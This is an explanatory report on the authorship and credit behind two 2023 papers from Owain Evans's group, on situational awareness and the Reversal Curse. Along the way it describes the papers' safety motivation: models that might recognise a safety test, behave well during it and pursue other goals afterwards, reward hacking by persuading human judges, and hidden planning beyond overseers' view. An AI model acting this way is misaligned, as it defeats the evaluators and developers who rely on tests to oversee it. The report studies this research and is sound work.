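# Who did what on the 2023 situational awareness and Reversal Curse papers: mentors, scholars and collaborators

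## The two papers, the eight people and the training programme

In September 2023 a group of researchers around Owain Evans, then at the University of Oxford, released two papers on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model can act on facts that appeared only in its training data, and what that ability would mean for safety tests. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described a very simple inference that models at the time failed to make. Seven people co-wrote both papers, and an eighth, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-wrote only the first.

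Four of the eight were scholars in MATS, a training programme that places early-career researchers with established ones for some months, and Evans was one of its mentors. Both papers include a paragraph on what each author did, which provides some evidence of how much of the work came from the mentors' agenda and how much from the scholars.

### What the papers claim

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a small dataset that the researchers choose. The group used finetuning in both papers because pretraining would have cost too much. Finetuning also let them train the model on invented facts that could not have been in its pretraining data.

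The first paper, on situational awareness, was motivated by a concern that a model could recognise a safety test before its release, behave well during the test and behave differently afterwards. Berglund and colleagues call the underlying capacity situational awareness and set three conditions for it. The model must know in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it. It must be able to recognise which of those stages it is in. And the knowledge must be self-locating, meaning that the model applies it to itself. They give the example of Brad Pitt with total amnesia reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt. They judged that base models at the level of GPT-3, which have only been pretrained, met neither the second condition nor the third.

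They therefore measured out-of-context reasoning, which they took to be a building block of situational awareness, rather than situational awareness itself. Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training to answer a prompt that does not contain them. In the simplest example, they finetuned a model on statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. Then they asked the model how Latent's AI would reply to a question about the weather. The right reply is in German, although the prompt mentions neither German nor Pangolin. They claim that models can do this kind of reasoning to a limited extent, but only with many paraphrases of each fact in the finetuning data, and that larger models do it better.

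The group also defined a stricter version, which they called "sophisticated" out-of-context reasoning. A model does this if a training document *d* influences its output on a prompt *x*, where the connection between *d* and *x* is not obvious and can be seen only by understanding both. The group admitted that they had no rigorous definition of "understand". They also barred the model from writing out intermediate steps, since overseers could read those. The absence of written reasoning has since become the core of the concept. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text that the model has in front of it. This definition is broader, so it should be kept separate from the earlier one when reading the 2023 work.

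The Reversal Curse is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it did not answer Tom Cruise. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues reversed the resulting 1,573 pairs, it named the child for only 33% of them. They treat this as only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Their direct evidence comes from finetuning on invented people. When a name came before its description in training, a model given the description was not detectably more likely to produce the correct name than a random one.

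The Reversal Curse is a limit on out-of-context reasoning, which makes it a natural companion to the first paper. Models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A", but GPT-4 easily makes the same inference when "A is B" is in the prompt. The finding therefore does not mean that language models cannot do elementary logic.

Both papers report on models from 2023 or earlier. Researchers still treat the Reversal Curse as a real weakness of transformers, the design behind most large language models. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, call it a basic generalization failure and conjecture, with supporting experiments, that it comes from how transformers represent concepts. They also present a different model design and say it is the first to break the curse without using specially prepared training data or letting the model look ahead at later words.

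### MATS in early 2023

MATS stands for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. At the time, the programme was called SERI MATS, after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

Candidates were matched with mentors at the application stage. The programme had a stream for each research agenda, and candidates applied to a stream by answering written questions specific to its mentor. They could apply to several streams, and MATS assessed each application separately on the answers and earlier research experience. Candidates could also propose an agenda independent of any mentor, though MATS warned that this would probably be more selective. MATS named seventeen mentors, including Evans, when it opened applications for the Winter 2022 cohort.

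Accepted scholars first trained remotely for six weeks, at ten to twenty hours a week. Those selected to continue then did about two months of full-time research in Berkeley. Two-month extensions, in Berkeley or London, were possible after that, subject to the mentor's review. The Long-Term Future Fund offered stipends of $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the research phase. Mentors were to meet their scholars for one or two hours a week and answer messages in between. That is little supervision for a forty-hour week, and scholars whose mentor gave no more time than that would have had to make most daily decisions themselves. Evans may well have given more, since each paper's contribution statement credits him with managing the project.

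Evans most likely supplied the general topic. MATS's default for this cohort was that mentors would choose the research directions at first and scholars would develop independent ones as the programme went on. (For the next cohort, in summer 2023, it described the choice as a collaborative process.) That default doesn't show how much room Evans left scholars to shape the specific project, and neither paper records how the choice was made in his stream. In his CV, Stickland sums up his whole time as a scholar as work on "measuring situational awareness in large language models" that resulted in two papers. This is consistent with a topic settled early, but people write CVs afterwards and often simplify them. Defining and evaluating situational awareness also came first in a list of Evans's topics that MATS published for a later cohort, but the papers existed by then, so the list is weak evidence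 about the winter of 2022–23.

### The eight authors

MATS names four authors as alumni in its entry for the situational awareness paper (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues). In its entry for the Reversal Curse paper (Berglund, Tong and colleagues), it names the same four as fellows, its more recent word for scholars. The affiliations below are from the situational awareness paper.

| Author | Affiliation, September 2023 | Standing in MATS |
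|---|---|---|
| Lukas Berglund | Vanderbilt University | Scholar |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | New York University | Scholar |
| Max Kaufmann | UK Foundation Model Taskforce | Scholar |
| Meg Tong | Independent | Scholar |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | Not among the scholars MATS names |
| Tomasz Korbak | University of Sussex | Not among the scholars MATS names |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Announced as a mentor for the following cohort |
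| Owain Evans | University of Oxford | Mentor |

These affiliations are from the time of publication and sometimes differ from those people had when they did the work, most clearly in Stickland's case. He joined New York University as a postdoctoral researcher in August 2023, after his months as a scholar had ended. During those months he was finishing a PhD in machine learning and language processing at the University of Edinburgh, according to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*. Although he was a scholar in the programme, he was already an experienced researcher. He had been publishing at the field's main conferences since 2019 and had done research internships at Facebook, Naver Labs and Amazon. From February 2023, while still a scholar, he also supervised two students part-time in another programme, SPAR, and in early 2024 he was mentoring MATS scholars.

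The affiliations listed for the other three don't establish their career stages. Berglund is listed with a university but no rank, and Tong with no institution. Kaufmann's affiliation was the Taskforce, a new government body, and the revised text of the Reversal Curse paper instead lists its successor, the UK AI Safety Institute.

Balesni and Korbak do not fit the division into scholars and mentors. MATS includes them among the "collaborators" on the first paper, but it uses that word for all eight authors, so it does not distinguish their role. They differ from the four scholars only in that MATS does not claim them as its own. Neither paper explains how they joined the group. At publication, Balesni worked for Apollo Research, a new organisation that studied deception in AI systems and ways of evaluating models for it. Balesni and Korbak did hands-on work alongside the scholars on both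 papers, including on the shared infrastructure for running experiments, and "collaborator" is a fair name for them as long as it does not suggest a smaller role.

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, was in effect a mentor on the first paper. Berglund and colleagues credit him with key concepts and with co-managing the first half of the project. However, there is no good evidence that he was formally a mentor in the Winter 2022 cohort. He was not among the seventeen mentors MATS named for it, though MATS presented those as its current mentors and could have added others. MATS did list him, along with Evans, as a mentor for Summer 2023, but applications for that cohort did not close until 7 May 2023. If the project began in January, the half he helped manage was probably over, or close to it, before any summer scholar arrived. He is not an author of the second paper, but the group thanks him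 for comments.

Evans was the most senior person on the two papers. The University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023), which hosted him for a seminar, introduced him as a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with a PhD from MIT. He had already co-written TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. He has mentored more than thirty junior researchers, in MATS and elsewhere, according to MATS (*Owain Evans*), though that count includes people who came after 2023.

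### Dates

MATS lists Stickland in its Winter 2022 cohort, while his CV lists him as a scholar from January to July 2023. These dates are consistent because the cohort began with remote training in November and moved to Berkeley in January. The standard two-month research phase was due to finish in late February, so he stayed about five months beyond it. Both papers thank SERI MATS for support throughout the project.

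- **24 October 2022.** Applications for the Winter 2022 cohort close.
- **7 November to mid-December 2022.** Remote training.
- **3 January to 24 February 2023.** Scheduled research phase in Berkeley.
- **28 June 2023.** The group consults the film database IMDb for its list of celebrities, which it uses in the Reversal Curse paper.
- **July 2023.** Stickland's time as a scholar ends.
- **August 2023.** The group cites the second paper as a manuscript in preparation, under the title "The curse of reversal".
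- **1 September 2023.** The situational awareness paper appears as a preprint, that is, before any peer review.
- **21 September 2023.** The Reversal Curse paper appears as a preprint.
- **2024.** The Reversal Curse paper appears at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Stickland's CV still lists the situational awareness paper as a preprint.

The June entry matters for questions of credit because it shows that the group was gathering data for the second paper at least two months before the first came out, when Stickland, for one, was still a scholar. The second paper was therefore not a quick sequel, although the two preprints appeared only 20 days apart.

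## What author lists and contribution statements can show

A mentor may do most of one kind of work on a paper while scholars do most of another. Six kinds matter for these two papers. Posing the question, or agenda-setting, means deciding what a project will investigate and why it matters. Designing an experiment means deciding what to train the model on, what to measure and what to compare the result with. Engineering means writing the code, building the datasets and running the training. Noticing an unexpected result means seeing something odd in the output and recognising that it deserves its own test. Writing and framing means drafting the text and choosing which larger claim the results should support. Managing means dividing up the tasks, tracking progress and deciding what to drop.

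These kinds of contribution are harder to separate when an idea passes from one person to another. Suppose a mentor suggests finetuning a model on a description of a chatbot and then testing whether the model behaves like that chatbot. A scholar builds the experiment and it fails, but it works after she replaces the single description with hundreds of paraphrases. The mentor posed the question and gave a first design. The scholar's change counts as design rather than engineering if it altered what the experiment could show. Making the code faster would be engineering, but the paraphrases are design because the experiment now shows only that a model can do this if it has seen the fact in many wordings, which is a narrower claim than the mentor set out to test. Both people designed this experiment, so a statement that named only one of them as its designer would mislead.

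In the situational awareness paper, Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model on one repeated sentence per chatbot. It scored at most 6%, and they attributed the difference from the untrained model's 2% to noise. When they trained it on paraphrases, it scored 17%. They do not record who thought of the paraphrases, or whether the same person had proposed the version that failed.

### Comparison with CRediT

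Publishers often record who did what with CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, which the National Information Standards Organization (NISO, 2022) developed into an American national standard. It has fourteen roles, and NISO warns in its *CRediT role descriptors* that the list is not meant for deciding who deserves authorship. The six kinds of work above match its roles only roughly.

| Kind of work | Nearest CRediT role | How they differ |
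|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | Conceptualization | CRediT also counts later changes to the aims |
| Designing an experiment | Methodology | CRediT adds "creation of models" |
| Engineering | Software, data curation, investigation | CRediT separates code, data and running the experiments |
| Noticing an unexpected result | None | Investigation means performing experiments or collecting data |
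| Writing and framing | Writing (original draft), writing (review and editing) | CRediT has no role for framing |
| Managing | Supervision, project administration | CRediT separates leadership from coordination |

Conceptualization is the role that matters most for the mentors' share, and it is loosely defined. NISO's website defines it as "Ideas, formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims", but the text of the standard has a semicolon after "Ideas". With the comma, only ideas about the overall goals seem to count, but with the semicolon any idea might. A scholar who suggested one extra comparison would then hold the same role as the mentor who proposed the whole project. Even on the narrow reading, "evolution" covers everyone who helped to change the aims.

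NISO defines Methodology as developing or designing methods and creating models. In machine learning, a finetuned model often comes from a routine training run, so "creation of models" could cover work that is engineering rather than methodology.

NISO defines supervision as oversight and leadership of the research, including mentoring from outside the core team. Any active MATS mentor would therefore qualify, whether they chose the research question or only advised on someone else's. Evans managed both projects, which is good evidence of supervision or project administration but doesn't establish who set the agenda.

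Even if the group had used CRediT, it would not have settled who did what. Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2025) describe their own work in CRediT terms in *Beyond authorship*, a study of contributions in the journal PLOS ONE. Maddi claims eleven roles, including all seven that Teixeira da Silva claims. A reader can tell that Maddi alone wrote the original draft and did the formal analysis. But both claim conceptualization, methodology and supervision, so a reader can't tell whose idea the study was.

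Berglund and colleagues described their contributions in free prose instead of using CRediT. Their statements give more detail about the experiments than CRediT would, because they name particular experiments and distinguish "designed" from "implemented". They are no clearer than CRediT about who came up with the research question. In the first paper, they credit Kokotajlo and Evans with "key concepts" on situational awareness, but also say that all authors contributed to the project's "conceptual underpinnings".

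### Author order and equal contribution

Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. The respondents found contribution statements helpful for seeing which skills each person brought, but they still relied on author order to judge who did how much and who deserved most of the credit, according to The Hospitalist's *Authors' contributions to studies often unclear*. Relying on author order in this way leads to mistakes about the two 2023 papers.

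On the situational awareness paper, Berglund, Stickland, Balesni, Kaufmann and Tong are marked with an asterisk for equal contribution, with a note that the order is randomized. Berglund's name comes first by chance, which is why people cite the paper as "Berglund et al." The five are the four scholars and Balesni, so the asterisk does not distinguish the scholars from other authors.

The asterisk for equal contribution also does not show who did the published experiments. Korbak, listed sixth, has no asterisk, although the group credits him with designing and implementing one of the three main experiments. Berglund and Kaufmann have asterisks, although the experiments credited to them are not in the paper. The asterisk may instead reflect time spent on the whole project, including work the group later dropped. That would explain Korbak's position if he joined late or worked part-time, but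 this is a guess, since the group does not say what "equal" refers to.

The Reversal Curse paper has a different arrangement, with Berglund as sole first author, four people sharing equal credit behind him, and Korbak again without a mark. The HTML copy of an early version is easy to misread because the words "Denotes equal contribution" appear next to Berglund's name, apparently because the conversion to HTML scrambled the footnotes. The numbers make the intended meaning clear. Each of the seven authors has a different number from 1 to 7, matching the seven affiliations. Tong, Kaufmann, Balesni and Stickland also share the number 8, and Evans alone has the number 9. The only two remaining notes are one for equal contribution and one for the corresponding author, with Evans's email address, so the 8 must mark equal contribution and the 9 the corresponding author.

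Berglund's first place is informative here and matches the contribution statement, which lists him as designing and implementing the paper's first two experiments. The order of the next four is harder to interpret because this time there is no note about randomizing. It does not reflect who discovered the Reversal Curse, since the group credits Balesni and Stickland, who are fourth and fifth. Berglund and colleagues kept the same order for ICLR, but the online conference proceedings list the seven names without any marks, so a reader who starts there would naturally take Tong for the second most important contributor and Stickland for the fifth.

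### From eight authors to seven

The situational awareness paper's bibliography listed all eight members of the group, including Kokotajlo, as authors of the unfinished Reversal Curse paper. Kokotajlo was no longer an author when that paper appeared three weeks later.

Kokotajlo's absence from the final author list was probably not a demotion. The eight names in the August entry are in the same order as on the first paper. The group had drawn the order of the first five at random, and a new draw would have had only a 1 in 120 chance of repeating it. Most likely someone copied the list as a placeholder before the group had settled who would be on the second paper. Kokotajlo's recorded part in managing also covers only the first half of the earlier project. The group may still have once intended him to be an author, and he or they may have decided otherwise. Either way, he may have influenced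 the second paper, which the group describes as inspired by the first.

### How reliable contribution statements are

People do not always describe their own work the same way twice. Ilakovac, Fister and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability of disclosure forms of authors' contributions*, measured this with 919 authors of 201 articles that a general medical journal received between July 2001 and December 2002. The corresponding author of each article first filled in a checklist of eleven possible contributions for every author. Each author then filled in a blank form about their own contributions. Of the corresponding authors, 69.7% gave a different answer about their own contribution on at least one item the second time. The researchers called the reliability of the answers low to moderate.

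That percentage is less bad than it sounds, because most individual answers could have stayed the same. If each of the eleven answers had an independent one-in-ten chance of changing, about 69% of people would change at least one. Still, a single tick on such a form is weak evidence.

The result applies only partly to the 2023 papers. The claim that someone "designed and implemented" a numbered experiment is specific, so six or seven co-authors can easily remember and check it. "Contributed key concepts" is much closer to a tick in a broad category, and two honest people could remember it differently. The lines about experiments therefore deserve more trust than the lines about concepts, although the concepts matter more for judging the mentors' agenda.

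There is some independent evidence that contribution statements correctly identify who wrote a paper. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) used LaTeX macros, shorthand commands in a paper's source files, to infer which authors had written it, then compared the results with 1,276 self-reported statements from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% had also reported writing. The method identified 69% of all those who had reported writing. The comparison was meant to test the method, but the agreement is also some evidence that the statements are accurate. The people the method missed may have written without leaving a recognisable trace, or they may have overstated their role, and these figures don't show which.

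A public code repository offers a more direct check on engineering work, because it records each change and who made it. It can also reveal contributors whom the author list omits. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) examined people who had contributed code to a paper's repository but whom the study's researchers had classified as non-authors. Some were correctly classified and others may have been misclassified, but people in both groups had often made a meaningful share of the changes. Both 2023 papers have public repositories, one under Stickland's account and one under Berglund's. Their histories could help test claims about implementation, although the number of changes is a poor measure of difficulty and reveals little about who designed what.

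### Gaps in the two statements

Both statements are very short, with one sentence for each author and two more for work that the group shared. Each sentence has to summarise months of work in words that the co-authors will accept, though they have different interests in the wording. Disagreement over credit is common in science. In an international survey of scientists by Ni, Smith and colleagues (2021), *The gendered nature of authorship*, more than half of the participants reported authorship disagreements, according to Physics Today's *Women in science face authorship disputes more often than men*. Neither 2023 paper contains any sign of a dispute, but people who expect to keep working together have a reason to choose generous and vague words even when they agree. In comments that Georgia Tech published, Sauermann said scientists were divided over more detailed statements because some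 feared that the detail could hurt teamwork.

When a contribution statement doesn't credit someone with a task, that is also only weak evidence that they didn't do it. *Why do you think you should be the author on this manuscript?* studied free-text answers from authors at a medical journal. The answers that didn't meet the official criteria for authorship came mostly from single authors and people on small teams. A single author has no co-authors to share the work, so a poor answer can hardly mean a small contribution. The researchers warned against inferring undeserved authorship from such answers.

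The two 2023 papers show that a contribution statement can leave out a discovery, so an omission isn't reliable evidence that someone found nothing unexpected. In the first paper, the group mentions discovering the Reversal Curse during the work, but the contribution statement doesn't credit anyone with the discovery. The entries for Balesni and Stickland list only other experiments and, in Stickland's case, writing. Three weeks later, the second paper's statement named both of them as discoverers.

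The most important omission is that neither statement records who proposed the project or who decided it was worth months of several people's time. "Key concepts" comes closest, but a person can supply the concept of situational awareness without suggesting that the group measure it, and a scholar could have suggested that after reading about the concept elsewhere. Evidence about who posed the question has to come from what these people wrote before the project began and what they have said about it since.

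## Where the question about situational awareness came from

Before the MATS project began, AI safety researchers were already asking whether a model might recognise a safety test and behave differently because of it. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* credits Ajeya Cotra with introducing the term "situational awareness" to AI safety, and Richard Ngo and colleagues with elaborating on it. When Berglund and colleagues first define the term, they cite *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022), by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, and a 2022 essay by Cotra. In the essay, Cotra warned that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to AI takeover unless developers take specific countermeasures.

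The group also took its two risk scenarios from earlier writing. One is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. A situationally aware model could use what it knows about its human judges to write answers that persuade them, whether or not the answers are true. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until the evaluation is over and then pursues different goals. The group cites Ngo, Chan and Mindermann for both scenarios and for the point that the catastrophic risks arise when a situationally aware model also has misaligned goals and is good at long-term planning.

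Cotra (2023), in *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, a talk dated 26 February, explained why the concept matters for testing. She imagined developers who find that bigger models need less safety training. A model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, might need tens of thousands of examples of good behaviour, while one with 100 billion might need 1,000 and one with 10 trillion only three. This trend could appear because large models are naturally inclined to be safe, or because they are quicker to work out what their trainers want, in which case they might drop the good behaviour once nobody could correct them.

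Cotra called the concept vague and expected that attempts to measure it would break it down into more specific measurements. She mentioned Evans's work in the same sentence, so she may have got that expectation from him.

### Kokotajlo's proposal of July 2022

The best early evidence about either mentor is a document by Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo (2024), in *Self-Awareness*, published a mildly edited version of a proposal he had written at OpenAI in July 2022, about half a year before the scholars arrived in Berkeley. He distinguished three abilities:

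- **Self-knowledge** is what a model knows about the model that bears its name.
- **Introspection** is direct access to some of that knowledge, without having to infer it from training data.
- **Self-location** is the link between that knowledge and what the model does. If a self-locating model learns that the model with its name should do something, it does it. Without self-location, this is just one more fact about the world.

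The proposal included ways to test for self-location. In one, the training data contains an interview with an engineer at an AI company. The engineer says the company will train its next model on text in which a fixed phrase replaces the personal details of anyone who asked for privacy. In a forum post elsewhere in the data, someone mentions making such a request. The model then has to continue a sentence in which this person says where they live. If it predicts the fixed phrase, it has combined two documents that the prompt doesn't mention and applied the conclusion to itself.

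Another test is even closer to the later experiments. Developers would train several models on a table listing each model's correct response to each prompt. Parts of the table would identify the models only by indirect descriptions. The developers would wait until the end of training to prompt the models, and then check whether each gave its assigned response.

Out-of-context Chatbots, the test suite that includes the Pangolin example, has much the same structure. The model sees no examples of the tested chatbots' answers, and some prompts identify a chatbot only by its maker. The main difference is that Kokotajlo wanted to know whether a model would apply a description to itself, whereas the suite's prompts tell the model whose reply to produce, so it doesn't have to recognise itself.

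Kokotajlo published this document more than five months after the paper, and it does not establish that Evans or any scholar had read it. But he worked on the project from early on, so the document's ideas could easily have reached it through him. He has also said that some of the evaluations he wanted at OpenAI were later built or influenced what others built. His examples were a later benchmark and "other papers" from Evans's group, which may include this one.

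### The paper's definition

Berglund and colleagues' definition has three conditions, and the one closest to Kokotajlo's proposal is that the model's knowledge must be self-locating. Their example, which comes from analytic philosophy, is an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt without realizing it is about him. Similarly, a model could know how developers test models of its kind and which answers score well, but not use this knowledge when it answers.

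In an appendix, the group restated the definition in terms of behaviour. A model *M* knows a proposition if it outputs "Yes" to any question that asks whether the proposition is true. *M* must know a set of facts about how developers make models like it. For any input from its training or test data, it must know that the input came from training if and only if it did. The self-locating condition uses a reward function *R*, which gives a score to each output *y* for an input *x*:

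If *M* knows that *ŷ* is the output with the highest *R*(*y*|*x*), then *M*(*x*) = *ŷ*.

The first half is about what the model says when asked, and the second is about what it does. Kokotajlo's proposal made the same link between belief and action. The group did not claim that its formalization was especially good or useful. One weakness is that a model that said "Yes" to everything would count as knowing every proposition and its opposite, though the group noted that one could also require logical consistency.

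The rest of the definition is less closely related to Kokotajlo's three abilities. Self-knowledge, one of the three, roughly matches the first condition. But the part about recognising the current stage of development is closer to what the group cites from Cotra and Ngo, and the definition does not include introspection.

Another appendix contains a more specific parallel, in the group's list of ways a model could benefit during pretraining from knowing that it is a language model. The group suggests that a model could predict its training data slightly better if it had read which people had opted out, since their documents would be missing or redacted. This is very close to the privacy test from 2022, and Kokotajlo is the most likely source of the suggestion. The list also includes an example about duplicate documents, which the group credits to a 2023 story by Jacob Pfau.

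Evans could also have supplied the idea of self-locating knowledge. In a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, he says he has studied analytic philosophy and describes looking for concepts that lack a full definition or a measure. The definition's resemblance to Kokotajlo's document makes it likely that Kokotajlo shaped it, but not that he wrote it alone.

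### From situational awareness to out-of-context reasoning

The group wanted to forecast when situational awareness would emerge. They believed that the base models of the time had very little of it, so most scores on a direct test would have been close to zero and shown no trend. They needed an ability that situational awareness depends on, that smaller models already have to some degree, and that changes smoothly with model size. They could then measure it in small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

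They identified out-of-context reasoning by asking what a model would need to pass an unfamiliar safety test on its first attempt. If the pretraining data includes a paper about the test but the prompt doesn't mention it, the model needs this ability to use the paper. Out-of-context Chatbots is a simplified version of this situation, with descriptions of chatbots in place of the paper.

I think out-of-context reasoning is the paper's main conceptual addition, but it isn't a direct measure of situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues call it only "plausibly" necessary for situational awareness to emerge in pretrained models. They also say that even a score near 100% on their main tests would not imply a dangerous form of situational awareness. After publication, a reader objected that a model could do well without any sense of self. The group agreed, and replied that the project had been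 motivated entirely by wanting to understand and forecast situational awareness. If that is accurate, the broad question came first and out-of-context reasoning was a way to make it testable.

According to a footnote, only the term "out-of-context" came from elsewhere. Its source was a 2023 paper by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Egor Krasheninnikov and David Krueger on what they called out-of-context meta-learning. Berglund and colleagues describe this as a model preferring knowledge from textual sources that made more accurate predictions during finetuning. Their own main experiments test whether a model can act on a description at all, rather than which sources it learns to rely on, but they call the earlier work "closely related", particularly to their experiment on reliable sources.

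By December 2023, Evans was giving broader reasons for studying out-of-context reasoning, and situational awareness was now one example among several. He said in a talk that if this ability improved with scale, models could form hidden plans or work out facts that developers had deliberately left out of the training data. If it stayed weak, people could monitor a model's plans by reading its written reasoning.

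### Evidence from early 2023

Cotra's talk is also the best evidence of when the work moved to out-of-context reasoning. She said that "Owain" was working on measuring situational awareness, and later that "Owain and Ethan" were getting results in which a model inferred something from its training data that was not in the prompt. This sounds very much like out-of-context reasoning, although she did not use the term. The scholars' scheduled research phase in Berkeley had ended two days before the talk.

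In the remark, "Owain" is clearly Evans, but "Ethan" is probably Ethan Perez, who neither co-wrote the paper nor is thanked in it. She may have meant a separate project, or two projects at once. If she did mean this one, the idea probably came before the name. The bibliography gives 28 June 2023 as the date the group accessed the paper by Krasheninnikov and his co-authors, though the group could have heard the term earlier.

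The funding also suggests that Evans was responsible for the broad question. Open Philanthropy, which paid for part of the project, describes three grants for salaries, office space and compute for research "led by Owain Evans" to evaluate whether machine learning models have situational awareness. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) dates the award to April 2023 and gives a total of $408,971, updated in September 2025; Open Philanthropy gives $443,716. Applications normally come before awards, so Evans had probably put the question to the funder by early 2023. Neither description mentions out-of-context reasoning.

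Situational awareness may have been a fairly new subject for Evans. The announcement for his 2023 seminar at the Schwartz Reisman Institute listed his current focus as truthful and honest AI, and his talk was about truthfulness, calibration and forecasting. But biographies in seminar announcements are often out of date, and speakers tend to present finished work. No document by Evans comparable to Kokotajlo's proposal is known from before the project.

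What Evans told applicants is also unclear. MATS's call for the winter cohort, *SERI MATS Program*, directed candidates to its website for each mentor's selection questions. Evans's questions from October 2022 would be the best place to find an early description of the project. If they already mentioned situational awareness, the scholars applied to work on a question he had chosen. If they covered only truthfulness or language models in general, the scholars could have had more say in choosing the question.

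### Credit for the concepts

The contribution statement credits Evans and Kokotajlo with "key concepts" and all authors with "conceptual underpinnings". Both can be true, because the project needed a concept of situational awareness as well as an account of out-of-context reasoning and of what would count as evidence for it. For example, the group found that models recall a chatbot's description more easily than they act on it. A scholar who saw why that distinction mattered would have contributed to the underpinnings without changing the definition of situational awareness.

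Neither line is specific enough to establish much about who contributed what. "Key concepts" could mean the definition, the risk scenarios or the idea of a building block, and Evans and Kokotajlo may have contributed different ones. They may have brought these concepts to the project or developed them during it. The contributions credited to "all authors" could range from comments in a meeting to the paper's central idea.

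The only individual credits that mention out-of-context reasoning are those of two scholars, Kaufmann and Berglund, who each ran experiments that "advanced our understanding" of it. Read literally, the statement credits the mentors with the concept that motivated the paper and these two scholars with a better understanding of what it measured. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because most of these experiments were unpublished and the phrase was a natural way for the group to explain briefly why they deserved credit.

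The statement also says that every author except Evans and Kokotajlo contributed to "precursors to Out-of-context Chatbots". The four scholars, Balesni and Korbak therefore worked on attempts that came before the published test suite. The statement doesn't say what these precursors were. They may have been rougher versions of the same test, in which case they show only that the design improved. But if they were attempts to measure situational awareness directly, their failure could have led the group to out-of-context reasoning, and the scholars' work would have changed the question itself.

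The available sources do not show exactly when the group moved to out-of-context reasoning or who proposed it. Kokotajlo is a strong candidate for the source of the underlying idea, because his 2022 tests already required a model to act on facts from its training data. But those tests also required the model to recognise itself, which the group thought base models could not yet do. Either mentor, a scholar or a collaborator could have realised that the test would still be useful without that requirement.

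## Who designed and built the situational awareness experiments

The credits for the experiments are much more specific than the credits for the concepts. Berglund and colleagues credit each published experiment to one or more of the same four authors: Tong, Stickland, Balesni and Korbak. They credit neither Evans nor Kokotajlo with designing or implementing any of them.

| Experiment | What it tested | Designed by | Implemented by | Also contributed |
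|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | Can a model act on a description of a chatbot? | Tong | Tong | Stickland (prompts for 1b) |
| 1c | Can it combine two facts to do so? | No separate credit | Stickland | Tong |
| Recall comparison | Is recalling a description easier than acting on it? | Balesni | Balesni | |
| 2 | Does a model favour the more reliable source? | Balesni | Balesni | |
| 3 | Can a description lead a model to a hidden reward? | Korbak | Korbak | Tong |

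The distinction between scholars and collaborators matters little here, because Evans lists all four on his website, along with Kaufmann and Berglund, as people he mentored in 2023.

### Experiments 1a and 1b

Tong designed Out-of-context Chatbots, and most of the other experiments build on it. The suite has seven invented chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo extracts a name from a text, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka always replies that it is helpful, harmless and honest.

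The training data describes these tasks but never includes an example of one, which is the most important rule of the design. If the data had contained German replies from Pangolin, a model could have passed by imitating them. After finetuning, the model gets a chatbot's name and a question, and has to reply as that chatbot would. Each chatbot has 100 test questions, and the main score is the average accuracy over the seven tasks.

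In Experiment 1a, the plain version, Tong finetuned GPT-3-175B, the largest GPT-3 model, on 300 identical copies of one sentence per chatbot. The model scored at most 6%, against a baseline of 2%. One pass through the data gave a better score than five. The group blamed this difference on noise, which came from the automatic grading of one task. That task was probably Albatross's, because they found incorrect answers hard to grade and had ChatGPT do it.

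Experiment 1b added 300 paraphrases of each description. It also added three extra chatbots, for which the model saw both descriptions and 50 examples of each chatbot doing its task. These three were meant to teach the model that a description predicts behaviour, so that it could apply this to the seven chatbots it would be tested on.

GPT-3-175B scored 17% with paraphrases and no examples. It did no better than the untrained model with examples and no paraphrases. With both, it scored 37% on the group's standard prompt, while the smallest GPT-3 model scored 10%. The group concluded that paraphrasing was both necessary and sufficient in their setup. Accuracy was already significantly above the baseline when only 10% of the descriptions were paraphrases and the rest were repeats.

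These averages hide very large differences between tasks. With both kinds of data, GPT-3-175B gave Quokka's fixed phrase every time, the right antonym about 70% of the time and the right calling code about 60%. It never answered in German as Pangolin, the paper's main example. The smallest model got nearly all its score from Quokka, whose task needs little more than repeating a memorised phrase, so its 10% average is weak evidence of reasoning.

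The group had picked the seven tasks ad hoc, so they also chose ten different ones with an automatic procedure and again found that larger models did better. They don't say who ran this check. It may be one of the "many ablations" (experiments that remove or change one part of a setup to see its effect) they credit to Tong.

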